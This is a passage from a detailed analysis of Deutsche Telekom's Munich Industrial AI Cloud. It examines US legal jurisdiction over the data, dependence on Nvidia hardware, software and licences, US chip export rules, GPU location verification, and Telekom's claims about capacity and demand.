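France has an example of such proof. The defence group Thales runs a cloud called S3NS on Google's technology. In December 2025 the French cybersecurity agency qualified about 30 of its services under SecNumCloud, a scheme for sensitive data that shuts out American-owned providers. Google owns 5 per cent of S3NS and has a non-voting observer on its board. Google puts its software updates on a quarantined server, and Thales decides whether to install them. Geraud de Lescazes told the Assemblée nationale that getting that far took five years. Telekom and its partners built the Munich facility in about six months. Like the Munich project, S3NS has a European company operating American technology, but a public agency has examined how S3NS is separated from Google.

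The work in Munich is also divided. Heise online reports that Polarise operates the hardware, which could mean anything from replacing broken parts to having full administrator access. Polarise (2025) describes its task more narrowly, as building and operating the specialised infrastructure from the power supply "up to the rack", the cabinet that holds the servers. Telekom builds its cloud on this base.

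Under that division of work, T-Systems would hold the administrator accounts, but neither Polarise nor heise online says who has which access rights. A technician with physical access but no password can still switch off a server or remove a disk, and can read the disk if it isn't encrypted. Customers should ask for both companies' access rules.

They should also ask who owns Polarise. It is a German company from Paderborn, but its press release does not name its shareholders. Kiara (2026), in *Start-up*, reports that the Australian financial group Macquarie is lending Polarise up to 117 million euros, partly to fit out the Munich facility. Lenders often gain rights over a company that fails to repay, though the loan itself does not make Macquarie an owner.

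A German operator is also not enough if the customer reaches the machines through an American company. Schindera announced that Perplexity, a US AI search company, would use the Industrial AI Cloud to answer German users' questions within Germany. Perplexity would still control the service, so US investigators could send their order to Perplexity, as they could if it rented the servers from Amazon.

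### Telekom's American business

Deutsche Telekom controls T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile networks, and earns much of its revenue in the United States. This weakens the promise that only German jurisdiction applies. Telekom cannot exclude US jurisdiction in a contract with its customers, because US courts decide for themselves which foreign companies they have power over.

US courts distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction over companies. Under general jurisdiction, a court can hear any case against a company, including one about events abroad, but the company must have very close ties to the place where the court sits. Under specific jurisdiction, the case must arise from or relate to what the company does in the United States.

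The most relevant precedent on general jurisdiction, *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), also involves a German company with a large American subsidiary. Argentine plaintiffs sued Daimler in California over its alleged part in human rights abuses in Argentina. The Supreme Court decided that the US subsidiary's car sales in California were not enough to make the German parent answer there for events in Argentina. By the same reasoning, owning T-Mobile US should not by itself expose Telekom to every kind of order from a US court. The Cologne scholars add that a US branch of the parent company, rather than a separate subsidiary, could be enough for general jurisdiction.

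Specific jurisdiction needs much less. Scrutinizer, a German IT company, had no office or staff in the United States and took payment in euros. It did have an English-language website, through which it gained 156 American customers between 2014 and 2017, and its US revenue in the 2017 financial year was just under 200,000 dollars. A US court could hear a case against it over that business. (The opinion credits this decision to the Supreme Court, but its footnotes cite a federal appeals court, the First Circuit.)

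Telekom does far more business in the United States than Scrutinizer did, but most of it is unrelated to the Munich cloud. A German manufacturer's files in that cloud are not part of T-Mobile's phone business, even though T-Mobile and the cloud's operator belong to the same group. If Telekom rented Munich GPUs to American customers, a US court would have a much better basis for ordering it to disclose those customers' data.

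Investigators could also seek the data through T-Mobile US, which has to obey American courts, but they would have to show that it controls the Munich data. A subsidiary cannot normally give orders to its parent, in this case Telekom. The Cologne scholars call it "less clear" whether a provider's parent or sister companies must comply with a section 702 directive. Telekom can improve its position by ensuring that nobody at T-Mobile US can access the Munich systems and by letting an auditor confirm this.

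The US government could still put pressure on Telekom. T-Mobile US needs American radio licences, so Telekom would have to consider how a dispute with Washington might harm its business. This pressure matters more for sanctions than for warrants. If fear was enough to make ProcoliX drop the ICC, Telekom might do the same, since it has far more to lose in the United States.

The opinion has drawn replies from opposite sides. BITMi, the German association of medium-sized IT companies, concluded that companies based, managed and owned in Europe are the safest choice (EGOTEC's *Data sovereignty with cloud software*). That description fits a purely European provider better than a group like Telekom. BITMi represents companies that sell such services, but its ranking follows from the control test.

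The lawyers Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider argue that the abstract risk from US law does not in itself make a provider unreliable, and that companies can still use Microsoft 365 in line with European data protection rules, heise online reported. Other experts disagree. Even if the three lawyers are right, their argument is about personal data, whereas a manufacturer's designs are mostly trade secrets. A manufacturer can comply fully with data protection law and still not want a US court to make the final decision on who sees its designs.

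### A warrant for a manufacturer's design files

Suppose US prosecutors suspect a German pump maker of stealing an American competitor's design. They want the pump maker's files, which it keeps in a cloud and uses to train an AI model.

If the files are at a US hyperscaler's site in Frankfurt, the prosecutors convince an American judge that they have probable cause and send the warrant to the hyperscaler in the United States. The parent company controls the files because it can tell its German subsidiary to fetch them. It may ask the prosecutors to go to the customer instead, or contest the warrant in court. It cannot use the CLOUD Act's special right to object, because Germany has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, but it can ask the judge to take German law into account. If it loses, it must hand over what it can read or risk penalties. If only the pump maker has the keys, the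 company may have only encrypted files to hand over. No German judge has to approve the warrant, and if the prosecutors obtain a secrecy order, the pump maker may not learn of it until later.

In Munich, the prosecutors have no American operator to send the warrant to. They can try Deutsche Telekom, but after *Daimler* they would struggle to show that a US court has jurisdiction over it in a case about files in Germany. T-Mobile US would reply that it cannot access the files. The prosecutors' remaining option is usually to ask the German authorities for legal assistance, and those authorities may still hand over the files if they decide that German law allows it.

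That advantage disappears if the pump maker has a factory in Ohio whose engineers can open the same files. A US court has power over the factory, so prosecutors can demand the files from its staff. Many German industrial companies have American plants or sales offices, so even if US authorities can't get their data through the cloud provider, they can still demand it through those US operations.

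### What a German operator changes

Replacing a US operator with Telekom gives better protection against US warrants and section 702 directives because it removes the American parent company, the main route by which US authorities could obtain data. This is an improvement even over Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which also has its machines and staff in Europe but has an American parent. The improvement depends on Telekom keeping its American business away from the Munich systems, and on what Polarise's staff can do in those systems.

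German ownership makes no legal difference to US espionage. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, allows US intelligence agencies to collect data abroad without the operator's help. The National Security Agency has confirmed that this includes exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications infrastructure. Customers need good security to protect against this, and a German owner does not guarantee it.

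The benefit also varies by customer. An ordinary manufacturer with no American plant gains protection against something that seems to happen rarely. A defence supplier or a public body has more reason to value that protection, because foreign intelligence agencies are more likely to want its data. Telekom might stop serving a customer that came under US sanctions, so a customer at risk of them should ask for a commitment to continued service in the contract.

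## Trace what still depends on Nvidia and the US government

The Munich facility has a German operator, but its GPUs were designed by Nvidia, which also wrote much of the software that makes them usable and has to obey US export rules. How much power this gives Nvidia or the US government depends on what Telekom already has and what it must keep obtaining.

### The equipment and software, layer by layer

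Telekom has now installed the planned 10,000 GPUs, according to T-Systems' *Industrial AI Cloud*. Schindera said the order was for more than a thousand DGX B200 systems and RTX PRO servers.

The two kinds of server do different work. Nvidia designs the DGX B200 and sells it under its own name. It has eight GPUs for training and running large AI models. Several computer makers build RTX PRO servers around Nvidia's GPUs. These GPUs also have special circuits for drawing realistic 3D scenes, which the B200 lacks, so they suit simulations of factories and robots.

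| Layer | Supplier | What Telekom needs after the purchase | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and servers | Nvidia; other firms assemble the RTX PRO servers | Spare parts and repairs | Servers with another maker's chips |
| Network between servers | Nvidia for the cards in the DGX systems, probably also for the switches | Spare parts, updates, some licences | Ethernet equipment from other makers |
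| Firmware and drivers | Nvidia | Security and bug fixes | Nothing practical on Nvidia GPUs |
| CUDA | Nvidia | New versions, free of charge | AMD's ROCm and similar platforms, on other chips |
| AI Enterprise and Omniverse | Nvidia | A paid licence for each GPU | Open-source or European software for many tasks |
| DSX OS | Nvidia, mostly as open source | Updates, and Nvidia network hardware for some functions | Other management tools, or Telekom's own version of the code |

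GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow network leaves them idle. Schindera mentioned 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable but not the maker of the switches. Nvidia is the most likely supplier because it has sold this equipment since buying the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020.

In Nvidia's published parts list for a related system, the GB200 NVL72, the operating system is Ubuntu, a version of Linux from the British company Canonical. The drivers, which are the programs the operating system uses to control the GPUs and network hardware, are Nvidia's. Nvidia also signs the GPUs' firmware cryptographically, and a GPU will not load firmware without a valid signature, so only Nvidia can fix a flaw in it.

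#### What Telekom has to keep paying for

AI Enterprise is a collection of tested programs for building and running AI models, and Omniverse is a platform for 3D simulations, such as a virtual copy of a factory. Nvidia requires an AI Enterprise licence for every GPU in a server that runs the software. Buyers of Blackwell DGX systems must pay for it separately, either as a subscription, which ends unless they renew it, or as a perpetual licence with five years of support. An older version of Nvidia's terms lets holders of a perpetual licence keep using the last supported version after support ends.

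The choice between a subscription and a perpetual licence affects how exposed Telekom is. *NVIDIA AI Enterprise Subscription Cost in 2026*, a price list from the German reseller pi3g, gives a price of 23,000 euros per GPU for a five-year subscription to AI Enterprise and Omniverse, and 28,000 euros for the perpetual version. For 10,000 GPUs the difference would be 50 million euros, about 5 per cent of the project's total investment. Telekom may well have negotiated a discount or licensed only some of the GPUs. Even so, the perpetual version would be fairly cheap insurance against a supplier that stops renewing, and customers should ask which version Telekom bought.

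Licences can also affect the tools that staff use to run the servers. Nvidia issues product keys and licence files through an online portal for its Mission Control software, which manages DGX B200 and other systems. If Telekom uses that software, it needs to know when the licence files expire.

#### DSX OS and its open-source code

In October 2026 vCluster Labs, a software company founded by German engineers, announced that it had helped Telekom deploy Nvidia's DSX OS in Munich (*vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026)). The deployment is meant to give each customer a private cloud on the shared machines.

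DSX OS is a set of separate programs for running an AI data centre rather than an operating system. Nvidia lists one that prepares servers for a new customer, another that detects a faulty GPU and moves its work elsewhere within seconds, and others that control where each job runs.

Nvidia would find it hard to take this software away. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA DSX OS*, most of the components have an Apache 2.0 licence, which does not expire and allows anyone to copy, change and use the code without payment. If Nvidia stopped publishing updates, Telekom could maintain the version it has. But the code favours Nvidia's hardware. For example, the component that keeps customers apart uses BlueField, Nvidia's own network processor. Telekom would have to rewrite parts of the code to use another maker's equipment.

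### How CUDA ties customers to Nvidia

Most AI developers never program a GPU directly. They use PyTorch, an open-source toolkit, which passes each calculation to a CUDA library that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips. PyTorch can also pass calculations to ROCm, the CUDA equivalent from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, so an ordinary training program may need few changes to run on AMD's GPUs.

Code that developers wrote directly in CUDA to save time or memory is difficult to move to another chip. They have to rewrite it, test that it gives the same results and then make it fast again. A customer that relies on a commercial program cannot do this and has to wait until the vendor supports another chip. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that switching also has costs outside the code, because a firm adapts its data, security procedures and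 employees' skills to one supplier's products.

CUDA makes it easier for customers to leave a US cloud but harder to leave Nvidia. A program that runs on Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon will usually run on Nvidia GPUs in Munich with little extra work. But every program that customers write in CUDA in Munich adds to the work of switching to another company's chips. If Telekom had chosen less common chips, it would have depended less on Nvidia but would probably have attracted fewer customers from US clouds.

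### Huawei and Google in Telekom's other clouds

Customers can combine the Munich GPUs with storage, databases and other services from T Cloud. Telekom launched T Cloud Public, the public part of T Cloud, with the Chinese company Huawei in 2016, when it was called Open Telekom Cloud. Huawei supplied hardware and a version of OpenStack, an open-source program for running clouds, while T-Systems ran the service in its own data centres.

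Telekom's announcements about Munich do not list Huawei as a supplier. A customer that also uses T Cloud Public should ask how much Huawei technology remains there, because it could otherwise reduce its reliance on an American company by relying on a Chinese one. T-Systems also has an American cloud partner, Google, with which it agreed in 2021 to offer German customers a version of Google's cloud with extra controls.

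### Chips already installed and chips still to come

A GPU can calculate without contacting Nvidia, so the machines in the Tucherpark would keep running if Nvidia broke off all relations with Telekom, as long as they had electricity, cooling and a working driver. A company that rents computing from a US hyperscaler is in a weaker position, because the provider can cut off its access by closing its account. Owning the machines gives Telekom time to respond to a cutoff, but it does not provide a second source of chips.

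Nvidia or the US government can refuse future supply, so Telekom is most exposed when it wants to grow. According to *NVIDIA B300* (Schilling, 2026), the expansion Telekom announced in November 2026 will add 20 megawatts and again use Nvidia chips, this time the newer B300.

Nvidia already attaches conditions to supply. In November 2026 it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). It also reportedly demands customer lists from "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, before it allocates chips, and can take the chips back if the data centre for them is late (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information). Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right and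 Nvidia treats Telekom as a neocloud, a US company could learn who rents the Munich GPUs, though it could not read their files.

### If Nvidia stopped sales and support on 1 January 2027

An example helps to show how quickly this would hurt. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 Nvidia ends all deliveries, repairs, updates and support for Telekom. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Telekom has 10,000 working GPUs, eight in each server, and none of the chips for the expansion have arrived.
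- It has no spare GPUs and cannot buy any from dealers.
- GPUs fail independently of one another, at a constant rate.
- Nobody disables the machines remotely, and all other suppliers carry on.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a suitable failure rate. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faults in GPU memory 72 times. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3 per cent of the GPUs, or about 9 per cent a year.

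This rate probably overstates permanent losses, since technicians can often restart or repair a GPU. The table's second case therefore assumes that only a third of the faults are permanent, which gives a loss of 3 per cent a year. Neither case allows for wear in old machines, and Blackwell GPUs use more power than the H100, so they may fail at a different rate. With an annual failure rate *r*, the number of GPUs left after *t* years is 10,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*.

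| Time after the cut-off | Working GPUs, 9% failing a year | Working GPUs, 3% failing a year | Servers with all eight GPUs working (9% / 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 9,920 | 9,970 | 94% / 98% |
| One year | 9,100 | 9,700 | 47% / 78% |
| Five years | 6,240 | 8,590 | 2% / 30% |

**After a month**, Telekom would have lost between 30 and 80 GPUs, but the software would run as before and customers would notice little. The first stage is fully booked, so without the chips for its planned expansion, Telekom would have to turn new customers away.

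**A year after a cut-off**, missing updates would still be a bigger problem than lost GPUs. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's software for running programs in isolated containers. On a shared server, one customer could have used it to take over the whole machine. Nvidia fixed it, but without updates Telekom would have to work around the next such flaw, for example by giving each server to only one customer.

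Some licences might also have expired by then. According to Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clouds, customers need a licence for the AI Enterprise programs but not for ordinary CUDA computing. A customer that trains its own model with open-source tools could therefore continue, but one that built its product on Nvidia's packaged programs or on Omniverse would have to replace them, unless Telekom held a perpetual licence.

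Broken GPUs would also disrupt training, because a job that needs all eight GPUs in a server cannot normally run on a server with a broken one. At the higher failure rate, more than half of the servers would have at least one broken GPU after a year, as the last column of the table shows. Technicians could move working GPUs from one damaged server to another, but they would have to do so without Nvidia's parts or advice.

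**After five years**, between 1,400 and 3,800 GPUs would have failed. The rest could still run simulations and smaller models, but they would be slow and expensive to run by the standards of the time, because Nvidia brings out a new generation roughly every year. Even without a cut-off, Telekom would normally be replacing most of the GPUs by then. A lasting cut-off would leave Germany with a shrinking, ageing data centre, and it would have those years to find another supplier.

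The result depends most on the assumption about spare parts. A stock of 500 spare GPUs, 5 per cent of the total, would cover about half a year of failures at the higher rate and more than a year and a half at the lower one. Telekom can buy them before any dispute begins, at a modest cost compared with a second data centre.

### How US export controls reach chips made in Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's GPUs, mostly in Taiwan. A GPU can travel from there to Munich without entering the United States, but the US Commerce Department can still claim authority over it under the foreign direct product rule.

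The rule has two conditions. The first is that the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from it, to make the chip. Practically every advanced chip meets this condition, because designers use American software and TSMC uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials. The second concerns who will receive the chip and where. If a sale meets both conditions, the seller may need a US licence, even if a Taiwanese company is selling to a European one. TSMC has strong reasons to comply, since it needs American machines and customers.

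An ordinary German buyer does not currently need a US licence for Nvidia's AI chips, because the licence requirement applies to other countries, above all China, and to companies headquartered there. The Commerce Department can change the list of countries by regulation, without a vote in Congress, and did so in January 2025.

#### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world but exempted some countries from most of it. Germany and 17 other allies and partners were in the most favoured group, so German companies could have kept buying the chips almost freely.

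Only ten EU states were in that group. Each of the other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs in total from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The European Commission objected that the rule divided EU members. A Polish manufacturer could still have rented GPUs in Munich, but a cloud company that wanted to build a very large data centre in Warsaw might have run into the limit.

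The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so the rule never limited a German purchase. But it showed how quickly Washington can introduce and drop licence requirements for countries that have never needed licences, including allies.

#### The rules and bills of late 2026

Current US restrictions target China, but some apply to data centres elsewhere. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Faisal explains that a data centre needs a US licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of "processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

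The points come from multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes 36,000 points. Telekom would reach the limit with about 333 of these GPUs, or 42 servers. Earlier US chip rules also covered subsidiaries of Chinese groups. If this one does too, it would apply to KUKA, a robot maker in Augsburg, Bavaria, that belongs to the Chinese company Midea. Telekom would then need the US government's permission to rent KUKA a large number of GPUs in Munich.

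The installed chips would keep working, but a US rule can restrict who may use them, and Telekom would risk its future supply if it ignored the rule.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely places for smuggling. Germany is not one of them.

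Congress may soon go further. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. None of the three is law yet:

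- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines to China, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules.

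Only the Chip Security Act seems likely to affect an ordinary German data centre directly, because its tracking is meant to find chips that have left the country where they should be.

#### Has Washington used export controls against Germany?

The US government is not known to have refused a German company AI chips, but it has used export controls against German companies in another industry. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe, so it extended its export ban to European companies that made turbines with American technology. AEG-Kanis, a German manufacturer, delivered anyway, and the US government barred it from receiving certain American goods. West Germany and its neighbours protested, and President Reagan lifted the measures in November 1982, after less than five months.

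The United States claimed authority over goods made in Europe because American technology had gone into them, a legal idea similar to the one behind today's chip rules. The precedent shows that allies are not immune to such measures, though their resistance can shorten them. But AEG-Kanis could defy the order because it already had a supply of American rotors, and a cloud company with no stock of GPUs could not do the same.

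### Location checks and the question of a remote switch

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool it introduced in 2025. The tool checks the identity and location of GPUs and can provide evidence for US Commerce Department audits. Nvidia presented the requirement as part of a wider programme to oversee how customers deploy and access its technology.

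It is unclear whether Nvidia's location verification for non-US neoclouds will apply in Munich. Telekom is mainly a telecommunications company, but its Industrial AI Cloud provides the same kind of service as a neocloud. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for refusing. The technical obstacle would be small because Telekom already uses DSX OS, which includes Fleet Intelligence, although operators can leave that component out.

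The tool relies on "attestation", a cryptographically signed report from the GPU about itself, which Nvidia supports only on Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin chips. The Chip Security Act also allows other methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies and "pings". In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is close to the server.

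The US chip industry's association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, researchers at Georgetown University estimate, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Munich from Shanghai but not one Munich data centre from another, and it does not show who is using the chip. The direct burden on an honest operator is therefore small. But the obligation itself would reduce German control, because a German company would have to report on machines in Germany so that an American authority could audit them.

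Knowing where a GPU is does not allow anyone to switch it off. In 2025, Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of building remote shut-off functions into its H20 chip, according to heise's *Nvidia's response to China*. Nvidia denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a hidden switch would be "a gift to hackers" and comparing it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

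Nvidia has a commercial reason to tell the truth, since a proven kill switch would drive away customers everywhere. But outsiders cannot inspect all of its firmware, so Telekom has to take Nvidia's denial partly on trust. A later update could also add a function the chips do not have now. Telekom can reduce this risk by blocking the servers' unnecessary internet connections and by testing updates on a few isolated servers first, much as Thales quarantines Google's updates in France.

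Nvidia's policy has also changed since 2025. In the same statement, Nvidia defended monitoring software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent", and distinguished optional features under the user's control from controls built into the hardware. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. Pressure from Congress led to that change without a new law, so a European customer would be unwise to assume that Nvidia's current shut-off policy is permanent.

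### Suppliers outside the United States

Nvidia depends on other companies too, and most of the important ones are not American. TSMC makes the Blackwell chips. It has started production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war there would cut off the supply of new GPUs to Munich and the hyperscalers, regardless of US policy.

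The GPUs also need fast memory, which Nvidia puts beside its AI processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this kind of memory, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. A shortage at these three companies can delay deliveries even when TSMC has finished the processors.

TSMC in turn needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. It relies on German suppliers, above all Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, so every Blackwell GPU is made partly with German technology. But ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government power over the company. Faisal reports that under the negotiated version of the MATCH Act, ASML would need US permission even to service restricted machines in China.

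China's influence comes from raw materials. It produces most of the world's gallium and germanium and processes most of its rare earths. Manufacturers use germanium in optical fibre, gallium in the lasers that send data through it, and rare earths in the magnets of chip-making machines. Beijing has required export licences for gallium and germanium since 2023 and for several rare earths since 2025. A data centre needs only small quantities, so stockpiles help, but replacing the Chinese refineries would take years.

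These dependencies would remain even if Telekom dropped Nvidia. AMD's GPUs also come from TSMC, and a European company that designed a comparable chip today would probably need TSMC's factories and Korean memory as well. Such a company would free its customers from Nvidia's licences and allocation decisions, but it might not free them from US export controls. The foreign direct product rule depends on how a factory makes a chip, and a European design from TSMC would still involve American software and machines.

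## Measure how much computing has moved to a European provider

Even with American chips, the Industrial AI Cloud can reduce Germany's reliance on US cloud providers, but only if it takes over work that would otherwise run on their machines. Telekom has published figures on the Munich facility's size and how full it is, but finding out where customers' work ran before, or where it would have gone otherwise, is much harder.

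### What 0.5 exaFLOPS can mean

The advertised 0.5 exaFLOPS works out to 50 teraFLOPS, or 50 trillion calculations a second, for each of the 10,000 GPUs. Schindera did not state the precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Engineers usually want 32 or 64 bits for car crash simulations, while AI developers can use 16, 8 or even 4, which a GPU processes much faster.

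The table uses approximate peak speeds from Nvidia's specifications. For the whole facility, it assumes 13 clusters of 512 B200s, because Abolhassan spoke of more than a dozen clusters of that size. It counts the other 3,344 GPUs as RTX PRO 6000 cards, the model that heise online named.

| Precision | One B200 (teraFLOPS) | One RTX PRO 6000 (teraFLOPS) | Whole facility (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
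| 64-bit | 37 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 32-bit | 75 | 120 | 0.9 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 500 | 17 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 1,000 | 33 |

Telekom's figure must be for 32-bit calculations. It is too high for 64-bit, at which even 10,000 B200s would reach only 0.37 exaFLOPS, and far too low for the precisions that AI developers use. At 32-bit, the 13 clusters of B200s alone would reach 6,656 × 75 teraFLOPS, or almost exactly 0.5 exaFLOPS, so Telekom may have counted only those chips. This is a guess, because its releases do not explain the calculation.

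If the guess is right, the advertised number understates the facility's speed at AI work by a factor of more than 30. It can also mislead in comparisons with other sites. A B200 is about 120 times as fast at 4-bit as at 32-bit, so an operator that quotes 4-bit speeds would seem far ahead of Telekom even with identical hardware. Counting GPUs of a similar generation is a cruder but safer way to compare sites.

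### A chatbot for 450 million people

According to Kühn, the facility has enough computing power for all 450 million EU citizens to use an AI assistant at the same time. Split equally, its 0.5 exaFLOPS would give each person about 1.1 billion calculations a second, which is very little for a language model.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs about two calculations per parameter for each token. At ten tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, the largest model that each person could use would have

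1.1 billion ÷ (2 × 10) = 55 million parameters.

That is less than half the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The 8-bit speed in the table is a fairer basis. It gives each person about 73 billion calculations a second, enough for a model with 3.7 billion parameters, roughly the size that runs on a good phone. Even this assumes that the GPUs run at peak speed, but in practice they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

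A model with 100 billion parameters, the size planned for SOOFI, would need 2 trillion calculations a second for each user. Running at a third of its peak 8-bit speed, the facility could serve about 5.5 million people at once, or just over 1 per cent of the EU's population. Few people are waiting for an answer at any given moment, so Kühn's claim is reasonable if it means that everyone could have an account. Taken literally, it holds only for small models, and serving everyone would leave manufacturers no GPUs for their own work.

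### Where the 50 per cent comes from

Telekom also said that the facility would increase Germany's AI computing power by around 50 per cent. Of its three figures, this is the most relevant to sovereignty, and others have repeated it widely. eWEEK's *Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom Unveil €1B AI Factory in Munich* (2025) applied it to "Germany's total AI capacity". At the opening, Söder spoke of a 50 per cent increase "in one fell swoop", according to Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud*. Another unit of Deutsche Telekom more cautiously wrote "up to 50%".

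All of them seem to go back to Telekom's own estimate. In heise online's version, the most precise one, the finished facility would provide about half as much AI computing as customers could currently book in Germany. This baseline excludes computers that companies own and use themselves. It probably also excludes research machines. If 0.5 exaFLOPS is half of the baseline, the whole baseline is only one exaFLOPS, and the supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, reaches that much by itself at 64-bit precision.

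The baseline would be equivalent to about 20,000 GPUs of the kind in Munich. Telekom's releases do not list the providers it counted, and the result depends heavily on whether it included the hyperscalers' German data centres. If it did, Telekom would have gained a third of the enlarged market for rented AI computing (0.5 ÷ 1.5), which would strongly support Klingbeil. If it counted only German or European providers, the facility's share of the whole market would be smaller and could not be calculated from the published figures.

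The estimate is also ageing. Telekom used the same 50 per cent in November 2025 and February 2026, although other companies were building too.

### From a third of capacity to "sold out"

When the facility opened in February, existing customers used more than a third of its capacity. In September the figure was over 60 per cent, according to *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German financial news site. On 9 November Abolhassan said, "We are sold out", according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* in the Swiss magazine Computerworld.

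These figures contradict a report by the German news agency dpa, *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (Ostfriesen-Zeitung), that the facility was full shortly after it started. They also imply a sudden rise, with customers taking as many as 4,000 GPUs in two months if capacity means 10,000 GPUs. A few large contracts could explain the rise. Telekom may also have counted machines in use in September and signed contracts in November, which would exaggerate it.

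"Sold out" may not cover every chip either. Abolhassan said that customers mainly want the "Blackwell" chips and that cards of "the other class" are harder to sell and need more explaining. All the GPUs in Munich are Blackwell chips, so by that he probably meant the B200s rather than the RTX PRO cards. TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* likewise reports that Höttges was considering an expansion after "Blackwell capacity" sold out.

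Demand for the B200s seems strong. Abolhassan said he could easily fill another six or seven floors from contracts in preparation, and Höttges said Telekom was already planning a third stage. But those contracts are not yet signed, and Abolhassan said they take a lot of effort. He said money, space and even electricity are available, but everyone who offers them asks whether Telekom can find enough customers to recoup the investment.

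### The November 2026 expansion

Telekom will spend just under 250 million euros to double the number of chips by adding Nvidia B300s, on top of the billion euros for the first stage. Höttges says the site will then be full.

Journalists disagree about the size of the expansion. Schilling reports that the facility will grow *by* 20 megawatts, while Bernhard and the Ostfriesen-Zeitung say it will grow *to* 20 megawatts. The headline of IT-Times' *Deutsche Telekom verdoppelt Kapazitäten in Münchner KI-Fabrik auf 20.000 Nvidia-GPUs* (2026) gives a total of 20,000 GPUs, but according to Bernhard, Telekom did not disclose how many chips it would add or when they would arrive.

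The figures of 20 megawatts and 20,000 GPUs for the whole facility cannot both be right. A server with eight B300 GPUs uses about 14 kilowatts, so 10,000 B300s would need around 18 megawatts before cooling. Heise online estimated that the first stage needs 15 to 20 megawatts including cooling, so the two stages together would need more than 30 megawatts.

The budget suggests that the smaller expansion is more likely. Spending 250 million euros on 10,000 GPUs would allow 25,000 euros per GPU. The first stage cost about 100,000 euros per GPU, including the renovation. A B300 probably costs at least 50,000 euros, including its share of the server and network. At that price, Telekom could buy at most 5,000.

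"To 20 megawatts" is the better reading, and the figure of 20,000 GPUs looks like a journalist's doubling of the original 10,000. It is unclear what Telekom is doubling. It may be counting only its faster class of chips, or its partners may be paying for some of the hardware. Until Telekom publishes a number, the safest estimate of the expansion is several thousand GPUs.

### Who uses the Munich GPUs

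Besides Siemens, Agile Robots and PhysicsX, Bernhard names four companies that use the service:

- Daimler Truck, the lorry maker
- Currenta, which runs chemical industry parks in the Rhineland
- Wandelbots, a Dresden company that makes software for programming robots

- Noxtua, a Berlin company that develops AI for lawyers

Telekom has not published how many GPUs each customer rents, so one of them could account for most of the use.

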